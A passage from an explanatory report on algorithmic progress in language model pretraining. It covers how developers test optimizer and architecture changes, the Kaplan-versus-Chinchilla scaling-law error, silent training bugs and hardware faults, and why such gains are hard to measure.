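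The answer also depends on whether a design like the 2017 Transformer counts as one change or several. It combined attention with normalization, shortcut connections between layers and a way of encoding position. The success of xLSTM, which kept much of that layout but not the attention, suggests that the other parts mattered too. Counting the parts separately makes the history look more like accumulation than a series of breakthroughs.

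The public evidence for the years after the Transformer fits many small improvements better than a few breakthroughs. Even Byrnes, who is skeptical of rapid algorithmic progress, combines several gains to reach an estimate of up to 10-fold since 2018: up to 3-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold from five smaller changes together, and perhaps 2-fold from techniques that the Gundlach study did not cover.

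Byrnes uses this history to judge an older dispute. One side holds that machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware, unless they switch to a different paradigm. The other side expects many more improvements that would take thousands of person-years to find and add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favors the first view. The speedrun is some evidence against that view, since contestants doubled the speed again in the 14 months after they had adopted most of the well-known techniques. But the doubling took 56 records, and some of those gains may be specific to the contest.

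A long run of small improvements doesn't rule out a large one. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* models how records improve in video games and on machine learning benchmarks, and estimates that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as recent ones. If records usually fall by 1%, an occasional record would fall by more than 10%, which is still far from a tenfold gain. No published change to the pretraining recipe since the Transformer comes close to the tenfold multipliers that Amodei describes, apart from the highest estimates for mixture-of-experts designs. Either those multipliers include better data or other kinds of training, or companies have found improvements they haven't published.

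## How developers test whether an improvement is real

Developers usually try a proposed improvement on small models, and then on larger ones, before they risk an expensive training run on it. A successful candidate goes through roughly five steps:

1. Train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare their losses.
2. Repeat both runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training text.
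3. Make the same comparison with several larger models.
4. Fit a scaling curve to each recipe and estimate the gain at the size of the planned run.
5. Include the change in a large run, usually along with other changes.

Any of these steps can make a useless change look like an improvement (a false positive) or a real improvement look useless (a false negative). The Muon optimizer is a good example, because several teams have tested it at increasing sizes and reached different conclusions.

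### Choosing a fair baseline

Many false positives start with a weak baseline. Researchers who propose an optimizer adjust its settings until it works well, but may run the old optimizer with settings from an earlier paper. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that several papers had compared their optimizers with AdamW, the standard one, run with settings from a GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast. Most new optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, so a better learning rate for AdamW could account for the whole gain.

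Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They started with settings close to those each optimizer's inventors had used, then changed one setting at a time, keeping the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values shift with scale, and for the largest model they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller ones.

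To measure a speedup, the researchers fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss. The best speedup over tuned AdamW was about 1.4 times. The speedups from Muon and the other fast optimizers fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speedup brought no visible benefit on ten benchmarks, where Muon averaged 66.98 and AdamW 67.15.

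In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about changes to the architecture. They tested more than 40 published modifications on a Transformer with 223 million parameters, and most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly minor changes, changes that added parameters or computation, and ideas first developed in the codebase the team was using. To rule out mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer modifications and again found that most did not help.

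Both of these teams kept the settings fixed, while Wen and colleagues tuned them for every optimizer. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. They also tried to improve one design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations, but its loss only fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. Wen and colleagues, however, found that even similar optimizers need different settings. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion. Tests with fixed settings show whether a change helps when a developer adds it to an existing recipe, but not how well it would do in a recipe built around it. Some of the modifications that failed these tests may therefore still be useful.

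Comparisons can also go wrong if developers stop the runs early to save money. The learning rate normally falls toward the end of training, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as it does. Narang and colleagues' results show that an early comparison can make a modification look better or worse than it is. After an eighth of the training, a modification called transparent attention was level with the baseline, but its final loss was clearly worse, at 1.874 against 1.838. Another, mixture of softmaxes, was behind at the same point but finished ahead, with a loss of 1.821, though it used almost 50% more computation.

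### How many runs it takes to see a gain

Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses. Narang and colleagues trained their baseline five times for an eighth of the full length, and the losses had a standard deviation of 0.005. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Fixing either the starting weights or the order of the text reduced this only to between 0.007 and 0.008, so developers have to average several runs instead.

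Suppose that a recipe has a reducible loss of 1.0, a scaling exponent of 0.05 and seed noise of 0.005. A 1.2-fold gain lowers the loss by

1.0 × (1 − 1.2^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.009

If the developer trains n models with each recipe, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.005 × √(2/n). With one run each, that is 0.007. The better recipe will have the lower loss about 90% of the time, but a useless change will also have the lower loss half the time. A common safeguard is to require a difference of three standard errors. For the expected difference to be that large, the developer needs

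n = 2 × (3 × 0.005 / 0.009)² ≈ 5.5

or six runs of each recipe. Even then, bad luck would push the measured difference below the threshold in more than 40% of such experiments. Detecting the gain 90% of the time takes 12 runs of each.

The number of runs rises steeply for smaller gains:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Fall in loss | Runs per recipe, noise of 0.005 | Runs per recipe, noise of 0.008 |
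|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.002 | 76 | about 195 |
| 1.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 51 |
| 1.2 | 0.009 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume a low exponent. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for Transformers, two runs of each recipe would be enough to detect a 1.2-fold gain at the lower noise level.

In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), Muon's loss on a model with 124 million parameters was 0.057 below AdamW's. That difference is about six times the spread between runs, which is enough to clearly separate the two optimizers. But Muon and three similar optimizers finished within 0.008 of one another, or about one spread, so the experiment can't rank those four.

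Testing many ideas makes lucky results more likely. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings once each, the best result will on average beat the typical one by about 0.009, as much as a real 1.2-fold gain would. Wen and colleagues accepted improvements of just over 0.003 in their search, so they may have kept some settings that were only lucky, unless their runs were less noisy than the ones above.

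Zhao and colleagues calculate that 19 useless modifications, each tested at the usual 5% significance level, would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time. In their own experiment, six modifications appeared to improve benchmark scores at 1.2 billion parameters, but only two remained after the team tightened the threshold to allow for the number of tests. They trained the baseline three times to estimate the noise, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points on the average of 12 benchmarks. They advise against trusting a gain of less than about 0.5 points.

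Some ideas fail when researchers repeat the experiment. Pre-pretraining means training a model briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before it sees real text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) describes three runs of each setup with 154-million-parameter models. Many setups reduced the amount of training text needed in one run but increased it in another, although one setup helped consistently. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a steadier benefit at 3 billion parameters, where the main effect kept its direction across three random seeds. The researchers had the budget to repeat only one configuration and ran the others once.

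### Testing at larger sizes

A change that helps at one model size may fail at a larger one. HybridNorm, which normalizes the signal before the attention step but after the following block, was one of the two modifications that met Zhao and colleagues' stricter threshold. At 3 billion parameters, its training broke down with all three random seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. This consistency suggests that the design caused the failures rather than chance, though the team did not test whether different settings would have prevented them.

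Seven other promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed. The best modification at the smaller size came sixth, and a combination whose gain there had not been statistically significant came first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller test can show whether a change helps but not which change helps most. All seven gains were larger than at the smaller size, but the team had trained the larger baseline only once, so an unusually poor run could explain some of the increase.

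The decline in Muon's speedup was partly due to the optimizers' settings. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues' models. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then used formulas to adjust the settings for larger ones. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size.

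The right formula for scaling the learning rate depends on the optimizer. As layers get wider, AdamW's learning rate should fall in proportion to their width, while Muon's should stay about the same in most of the network. Developers who apply AdamW's rule to Muon therefore slow its learning more and more as the model grows. When Qiu and colleagues did this, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, which would have led many developers to reject it.

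Wen and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each optimizer, so they had not made exactly that mistake. But at 1.2 billion parameters, they checked the formulas' predictions with a full search only for AdamW. The two studies also used different batch sizes (the amount of text processed between updates to the model). This is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Muon benefits from large batches and Qiu and colleagues used smaller ones.

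In a follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point to weight decay as part of the explanation. They replaced it with Hyperball, which rescales each weight matrix to its original overall size after every step and fixes the size of each update. By their measure of speedup, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained using Muon with ordinary weight decay needed about 10% less text than AdamW's curve implied, and one trained using Muon with Hyperball needed 20% to 30% less. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that scaling weight decay correctly matters about as much as scaling the learning rate.

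The original study had forecast that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In the follow-up, Muon with Hyperball finished 0.04 below AdamW at 8 billion. That difference is large compared with typical seed noise, but some of it may come from tuning, because the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. The result also does not directly test the forecast, which was for Muon without Hyperball.

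### Predicting the result of the large run

Developers can't repeat the comparison at full size, so they extrapolate from smaller models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law, but only when researchers search for good settings far more thoroughly than most do. With 4 configurations at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it took 256 to make it accurate. Small models are harder to tune than large ones. Only 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning can therefore make small experiments look less informative than they are.

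Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed. If the large run's reducible loss is 0.5 and the exponent on compute is 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the inferred compute by a factor of about 1.5.

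Lourie and colleagues illustrated both points with the old question of whether to normalize the signal before or after each block of a Transformer. The field took almost three years to settle on normalizing before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters. For much larger models, the answer depended on whether they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss. Under that assumption, normalizing before stayed ahead, but when they let the two values differ, normalizing after appeared to overtake it at sizes they had not tested. They chose normalizing before partly because it was easier to tune and did better near the sizes they had tested.

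The choice of formula can also hide a trend. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) criticizes an earlier comparison of Muon and AdamW that fitted loss to compute alone. The earlier researchers had noticed that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, but their formula could not represent this because it had no term for model size.

Among models trained on the same data, those with lower loss usually perform better. This held in Lourie and colleagues' small models, but Zhao and colleagues found exceptions among changes to attention. One change replaced softmax, the step that makes the attention weights add up to 1, with a simpler function. Its loss was 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower. Zhao and colleagues warn that a ranking by loss would have missed the problem. But a 2.4% rise is already a bad result, since offsetting it would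 take about 60% more compute at a scaling exponent of 0.05. A careful developer would have rejected the change based on its loss, but would have had little idea how much harm it did.

The large run also needs good settings. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing the learning rate from small experiments: fitting a curve to the best values at several model sizes, and using a formula to transfer a value from a small model. They found that the widely used transfer method did worse in large-scale training. Qiu and colleagues, who relied on a version of the transfer method, also advise caution when a model is more than ten times as wide as the one the developer tuned.

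*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the paper adds that small experiments alone cannot establish whether such a prediction will hold; that requires a larger run.

### Ideas that developers can't afford to check

If developers increase a model's parameters and training text in proportion, compute grows with the square of the model's size. One run at 1 billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. Training a test model one-tenth the size of the planned model takes 1% of the planned run's compute. Testing 100 ideas once each at that size would take as much compute as the planned run, and testing them six times each would take six times as much. Lourie and colleagues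 cite estimates that experiments already account for most of the cost of developing a model.

Developers have reason to save large tests for ideas that did well in small ones. They also have reason to reject doubtful ideas, because a bad change can ruin an expensive run, while nobody sees what they lose by rejecting a good one. Both practices are a serious problem for gains that depend on scale, which, as Forethought points out, need tests at many sizes and may not beat a well-tuned baseline at the small ones.

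Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits were not obvious. Developers of larger models, including Google's PaLM, later adopted it. The example fits only partly, because Josephson's team estimates that the method saves no training compute. A test of pretraining loss would not have shown its value at any model size.

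How large a test has to be is debated. Tom Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, since progress has not slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Experiments of that size could reveal many gains that depend on scale and that an academic team would miss, so Davidson and Josephson could both be right about the leading companies.

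Developers can also miss an idea that needs another change to work well. For example, a team that tested Muon only with ordinary weight decay, and not with Hyperball, would have seen less than half the gain at 1.2 billion parameters. Testing every pair from a list of 20 ideas would take 190 experiments, so developers can try only the combinations they have some reason to expect will work.

### Which gains the tests catch

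The tests are most reliable for a gain of at least 1.2-fold that appears at every size, works with the existing settings and does not involve new data. For example, the now-standard activation function SwiGLU lowered the early loss by 0.055 in Narang and colleagues' tests, which was eleven times the seed noise. A tenfold gain of this kind would lower the loss by 0.11 in the worked example, and a single pair of runs would be enough to detect it.

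Tests at several sizes can also catch a gain that depends on scale, if developers don't drop the idea before running the larger tests. Suppose a change gives no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP and a tenfold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, with the gain growing by the same factor for each tenfold increase in compute. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP alone would show no gain, but by 10²¹ FLOP the gain would already be 1.9-fold, which is easy to see.

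Very small gains are hard to confirm one at a time, since confirming a 1.05-fold gain takes 76 runs of each recipe in the worked example. Developers can test a group of such changes together, but they may miss a few that do harm.

Improvements to data are the hardest to test, though they may have contributed more to progress than better recipes. Because loss is not a fair way to compare datasets, Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes the usual alternative of training a small model on each candidate dataset with the same fixed settings and ranking the datasets by loss. Those settings may suit one dataset better than another, and the best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

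## Gains that developers themselves missed

Tests like these help only with changes that a developer thinks of making. Between 2020 and 2022, several companies trained language models that were far too large for their compute budgets, and some wasted more than half of their training compute. Other developers have lost training time to software bugs and faulty chips that they didn't notice for days.

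### Too many parameters and too little text

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to estimate how best to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they concluded. Other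 developers went further than this and made their models larger while keeping the training text at about 300 billion tokens.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways: by finding the lowest loss any training run reached at each level of compute, by varying model size at nine fixed compute budgets, and by fitting a formula to all the final losses. The best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. Model size and the amount of text should therefore grow at about the same rate, roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold.

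Their scaling law, which Ho and colleagues later extended, shows why. It has one term for the error from a model being too small and another for the error from too little text. Adding parameters or text brings diminishing returns, so lowering the loss with the least compute requires keeping the two in balance. For DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text, the first term was about 0.05 and the second about 0.22, so extra parameters could have lowered the loss by at most about 0.05.

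To test the prediction, DeepMind used the same amount of compute as for Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62 tasks from another collection. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed much less compute to run. DeepMind also changed the optimizer and the tokenizer slightly, so the new split of compute between model size and training data may not explain the whole improvement.

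Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the wasted compute. They calculate the loss it predicts for a model, then find the combination of parameters and tokens that gives the same predicted loss with the least compute. The estimate depends on the fitted constants. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the original constants and a second set from researchers at Epoch AI, who reported correcting minor errors in the fit.

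| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute used ÷ compute needed, original constants | Epoch AI's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Gopher used two to three times as much compute as it needed. Under Epoch AI's scaling-law constants, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have matched it with half the compute. Yet the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 0.03 to 0.05. The waste grows with the compute budget, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 3.7-fold for 2023 budgets.

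Later work has supported the correction. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts and found that the main results held up. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that predicts losses more accurately in most of its tests, so estimates of the best split may still change. Many newer models are trained on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to developers wanting small models that are cheap to run.

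### How the earlier study went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and had used losses from partway through these runs as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate had hardly fallen by then, so the losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to end there.

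Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected one feature of the setup at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. The table gives the exponent for model size after each step, for models trained on filtered web text.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
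|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Compute of the final layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Matching the schedule to each run made little difference, and three other mistakes were responsible. The last setup even reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate.

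Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by the final layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Porian and colleagues' models, leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the largest model and 90% for the smallest. This makes small models appear smaller than they are, and the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

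The second mistake was a long warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. It lasted 1.6 billion tokens, more text than the smallest models should have used in total. These models did best when they trained past the warmup, so the best amount of text looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The third mistake was to use the same large batches for every model, which left the small ones with only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and adjusted for it, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

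Pearce and Song found the main cause using only the figures in the two papers. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left the vocabulary layers out of the parameter count, and restricted it to the model sizes in the 2020 study. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then checked the result with five models of under 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 counting every parameter and 0.74 leaving out the vocabulary layers.

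The flawed setup produced results that looked sound. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, a power law with the wrong exponent explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. The mistakes also nearly canceled out in the plot of loss against compute, because poor settings raised the losses of small models while leaving out the final layer understated their compute. The curve almost coincided with the one from the corrected setup, so checking it alone would not have revealed the mistakes.

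### Why the correction took two years

Hoffmann and colleagues published their paper 26 months after Kaplan and colleagues. One likely reason for the delay is that the oversized models still outperformed their predecessors. Developers could usually afford to train a model of that size only once, so they compared it with the previous year's model and never with a smaller one they could have trained for the same money.

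Developers also could not detect the problem by comparing their models, because they had trained them all on about 300 billion tokens and had no evidence of what a trillion would do. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) demonstrates a similar difficulty with scaling laws fitted to models that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. When these laws were used to predict the losses of models with other ratios, the 2020 formula explained on average only half of the variation in those losses, and the 2022 formula 78%.

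Kaplan and colleagues' own paper contained warnings. They cited a 2017 study in which the amount of data had to grow faster than the model, and they pointed out a contradiction in their own results. Text was supposed to grow as C^0.27, where C is training compute, but to avoid overfitting (memorizing the training text instead of learning from it) it had to grow as C^0.54. They calculated that their predictions would break down by about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point. Developers were within that range in two years, when Gopher used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The contradiction turned out to have a simpler explanation, which was that the advice on how much text to use was wrong.

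A shortage of compute does not explain why developers missed these gains. Porian and colleagues' search for good settings and one of their scaling experiments together took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Gopher's training compute. They had the advantage of knowing which answer to look for, but DeepMind or OpenAI could easily have run a broader search.

### Faults that don't stop a training run

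The oversized models resulted from a bad decision. A silent training fault can occur even when the developer decided everything correctly, because the software or hardware doesn't carry out those decisions.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues) describes such a fault in BLOOM-176B, an open model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The training software split most layers among several GPUs but kept a full copy of certain small layers on each one. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug caused gradient clipping, which limits the size of each correction to the model, to work on only the first GPU for those layers, so the copies gradually drifted apart. The loss looked normal because each GPU was still using its own copy. The developers discovered the problem after ten days, while investigating a different error, and spent nine more days merging the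 copies and limiting the damage.

Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes a recorded conversation in which OpenAI's engineers recalled a PyTorch bug that caused several seemingly unrelated problems during training. When they voted on the most likely cause, the real one got the fewest votes. It was a simple summation that failed in a part of the code that most programs never reach, and fixing it solved all the problems at once. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function as torch.sum and describes its effects as silent correctness failures. The bug also crashed the run once every hundred or thousand steps, which the engineers could easily have dismissed, but they kept looking for the cause.

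The most detailed evidence comes from *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 20 bugs in production training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps because the corrections to the model had become unusually large. Expert engineers spent five days switching features on and off without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few numbers on one GPU when the text contained a rare pattern of tokens. At the first affected step, the loss changed by only 0.00001. The faulty code had been in PyTorch for seven years.

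Chips can also produce wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs at ByteDance that did this. Standard tests miss more than 60% of such chips, partly because many make mistakes only with particular data. About 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation, so testing new chips is not enough. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The loss jumped at different steps in at least six of the runs, while others went normally. The paper also cites a report from Meta that hardware failures interrupted training on 16,000 GPUs every 2.78 hours, and that silent corruption caused about 1.4% of these interruptions. That is about one case every eight days.

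Such cases also occur on ordinary hardware and in smaller runs. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors, mostly from public bug reports, and traced about a third to the user's code and another third to the training framework. Some silent errors affect the reported loss. AI Engineer describes a bug, which Daniel Han's company Unsloth fixed, in how programs averaged the losses from groups of tokens. If one group has 100 tokens and another has 900, a simple average of the two losses gives each token in the smaller group nine times as much weight as each token in the larger one.

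### Why the loss curve is a poor alarm

A falling loss curve shows that the model is learning, but a developer needs to know how fast the loss should fall to tell whether a fault is slowing it. A fault present from the first step causes no sudden change in the curve. A fault that starts later may affect only a few numbers among billions, and once averaged into the loss, its effect can be hidden by the normal variation between batches of text.

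Engineers often check new training software by comparing its loss with that of a trusted version. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers typically accept a difference of a few percent. In one example, a bug took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to change the loss by 3%. This tolerance is much too generous late in training. If a model has a loss of 2.40, of which 0.50 is reducible, a 3% increase is 0.072. Wasting three-quarters of the compute would raise the loss by the same amount if the scaling exponent were 0.093, and more than 90% would have to be wasted if it were 0.05.

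TTrace instead compares the intermediate results of two runs, layer by layer. One run uses a small version of the model on a single device, where mistakes are less likely, and the other uses the distributed software with the same starting weights and data. To decide how large a difference is acceptable, TTrace first repeats the single-device run with tiny changes to the input and measures how much rounding errors grow. It found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

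OpGuard requires an exact match. Engineers fix the random seeds and the order of the data, run the suspect software and a reference version from the same saved model, and record a short fingerprint of the numbers at matching points. The first mismatch shows where to look. For 11 of the bugs at ByteDance, engineers had taken four hours to two weeks to find the cause by hand. OpGuard reduced this to 5 to 30 minutes. In the same evaluation, TTrace detected only 11 of the 20 bugs, because some errors were smaller than its allowance for rounding.

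A third approach checks training against rules, without a reference run. TrainCheck, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, learns these rules from programs that work correctly. One such rule is that copies of a layer must stay identical. TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step. But these comparisons and rules reveal only differences from a reference, so they cannot find a mistake that the reference shares. They would not have caught the mistake in Gopher, whose software did what DeepMind intended.

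### How much compute the faults cost

The oversized models are good evidence that developers can lose a factor of two or more in efficiency without knowing it. No published fault in a large training run has a comparable estimate of the compute lost. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug in a small model and found that merging the mismatched copies raised the test loss by 4.7% after 4,000 steps. If loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.093, that increase equals a loss of at least a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 in compute, and more if much of the loss is irreducible. The bug could have reduced BLOOM's efficiency by as much, but its developers found and repaired it, and a short run of a small model is weak evidence of the effect on BLOOM.

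Zheng and colleagues estimate that when a faulty chip damages part of a training run, repeating that part adds at most about 1.5% to the run's compute. Finding the chip by rerunning the software can take much more compute. If the fault shows up in only 0.01% of attempts to reproduce it, the search would take about 2.9 times the compute of the whole run. ByteDance avoids this search by giving two halves of its cluster the same data and looking for the first difference.

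The only missed gain near a factor of ten in this evidence comes from a user forum. A program enlarged its training images to 1,024 pixels on each side instead of 224, so it processed about 21 times as many pixels. A large company would probably notice a slowdown of that size. A fault that makes the model learn less from each step without changing the speed is harder to notice, but no published case shows such a fault wasting 90% of a large training run.

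### Ideas that had to wait

Developers sometimes know about an idea for years before they use it. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. The essential methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but large networks became practical only when researchers could train them on GPUs, chips designed for video games.

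The competition between LSTMs and Transformers fits this account fairly well. GPUs are fast because they perform many calculations at once, and the Transformer, unlike the LSTM, doesn't have to process text one token at a time. The success of xLSTM, the redesigned LSTM that trains in parallel, is consistent with this, but its designers made so many other changes that its success doesn't show how much of the LSTM's earlier disadvantage came from the hardware.

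Developers passed over other ideas for different reasons. They had little need for multi-query attention until models were large enough to run short of memory. Developers who ignored approximate forms of attention missed a gain under the definition of algorithmic efficiency used for most estimates. But they were right to ignore them, because using fewer operations often saved no time on real chips.

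The mistake that affected Gopher may also have led researchers to underestimate mixture-of-experts models. A 2022 study found that the advantage of these models shrinks as they grow. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the study had used a fixed number of training tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and so might have underestimated the benefit. In later estimates the advantage grows with compute, which suggests that Hoffmann and colleagues were right. In this case the hardware was available, but a faulty experiment made the models look less promising than they were.

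The hardware lottery is a plausible explanation for some delays, but it is hard to test. People usually apply it after an idea has succeeded, when it is easy to see what had been missing. They can't easily tell whether an idea that looks bad today needs a new chip or is just bad.

### The missed gains that nobody has found

Some of the best-funded laboratories in the world missed a twofold gain for two years, and a bug stayed in one of the most widely used machine learning libraries for seven years. These cases can't show that many more gains and bugs remain undiscovered, because people can only write about the ones they have found.

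How these faults were found also affects which ones are on record. ByteDance found 13 of its 23 faulty GPUs because they disrupted live training, and the other 10 because they failed tests that used real training workloads. Hugging Face found the BLOOM bug by accident. Faults that only make a model slightly worse are underrepresented compared with those that cause crashes, jumps in the loss or mismatched copies. The reported delays of ten days and two years are also biased, because they leave out problems that are still undiscovered. The bias in size could go either way, since large losses are easier to notice but also more interesting to publish.

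Software testers can estimate how many bugs they have missed by having two teams search the same program independently. If each team finds 20 bugs and 10 of them are the same, the program probably has about 40. The method is less reliable when both teams tend to miss the same things, as AI developers probably do, because they read the same papers, use the same libraries and copy one another's settings. In 2021, for example, most leading laboratories would have wrongly agreed that 300 billion tokens was enough to train a large language model.

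## Gains kept inside companies

A company may know exactly how efficient its training is without publishing the figure. To calculate the company's gain over a published recipe, an outsider would need to know how much compute the company used and how much the recipe would need to reach the same performance. Open models give a rough idea of what the recipe would need, but most leading companies keep their own training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they estimate four times the true amount, for example, the gain they calculate will be a quarter of its real size.

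### What outsiders can observe

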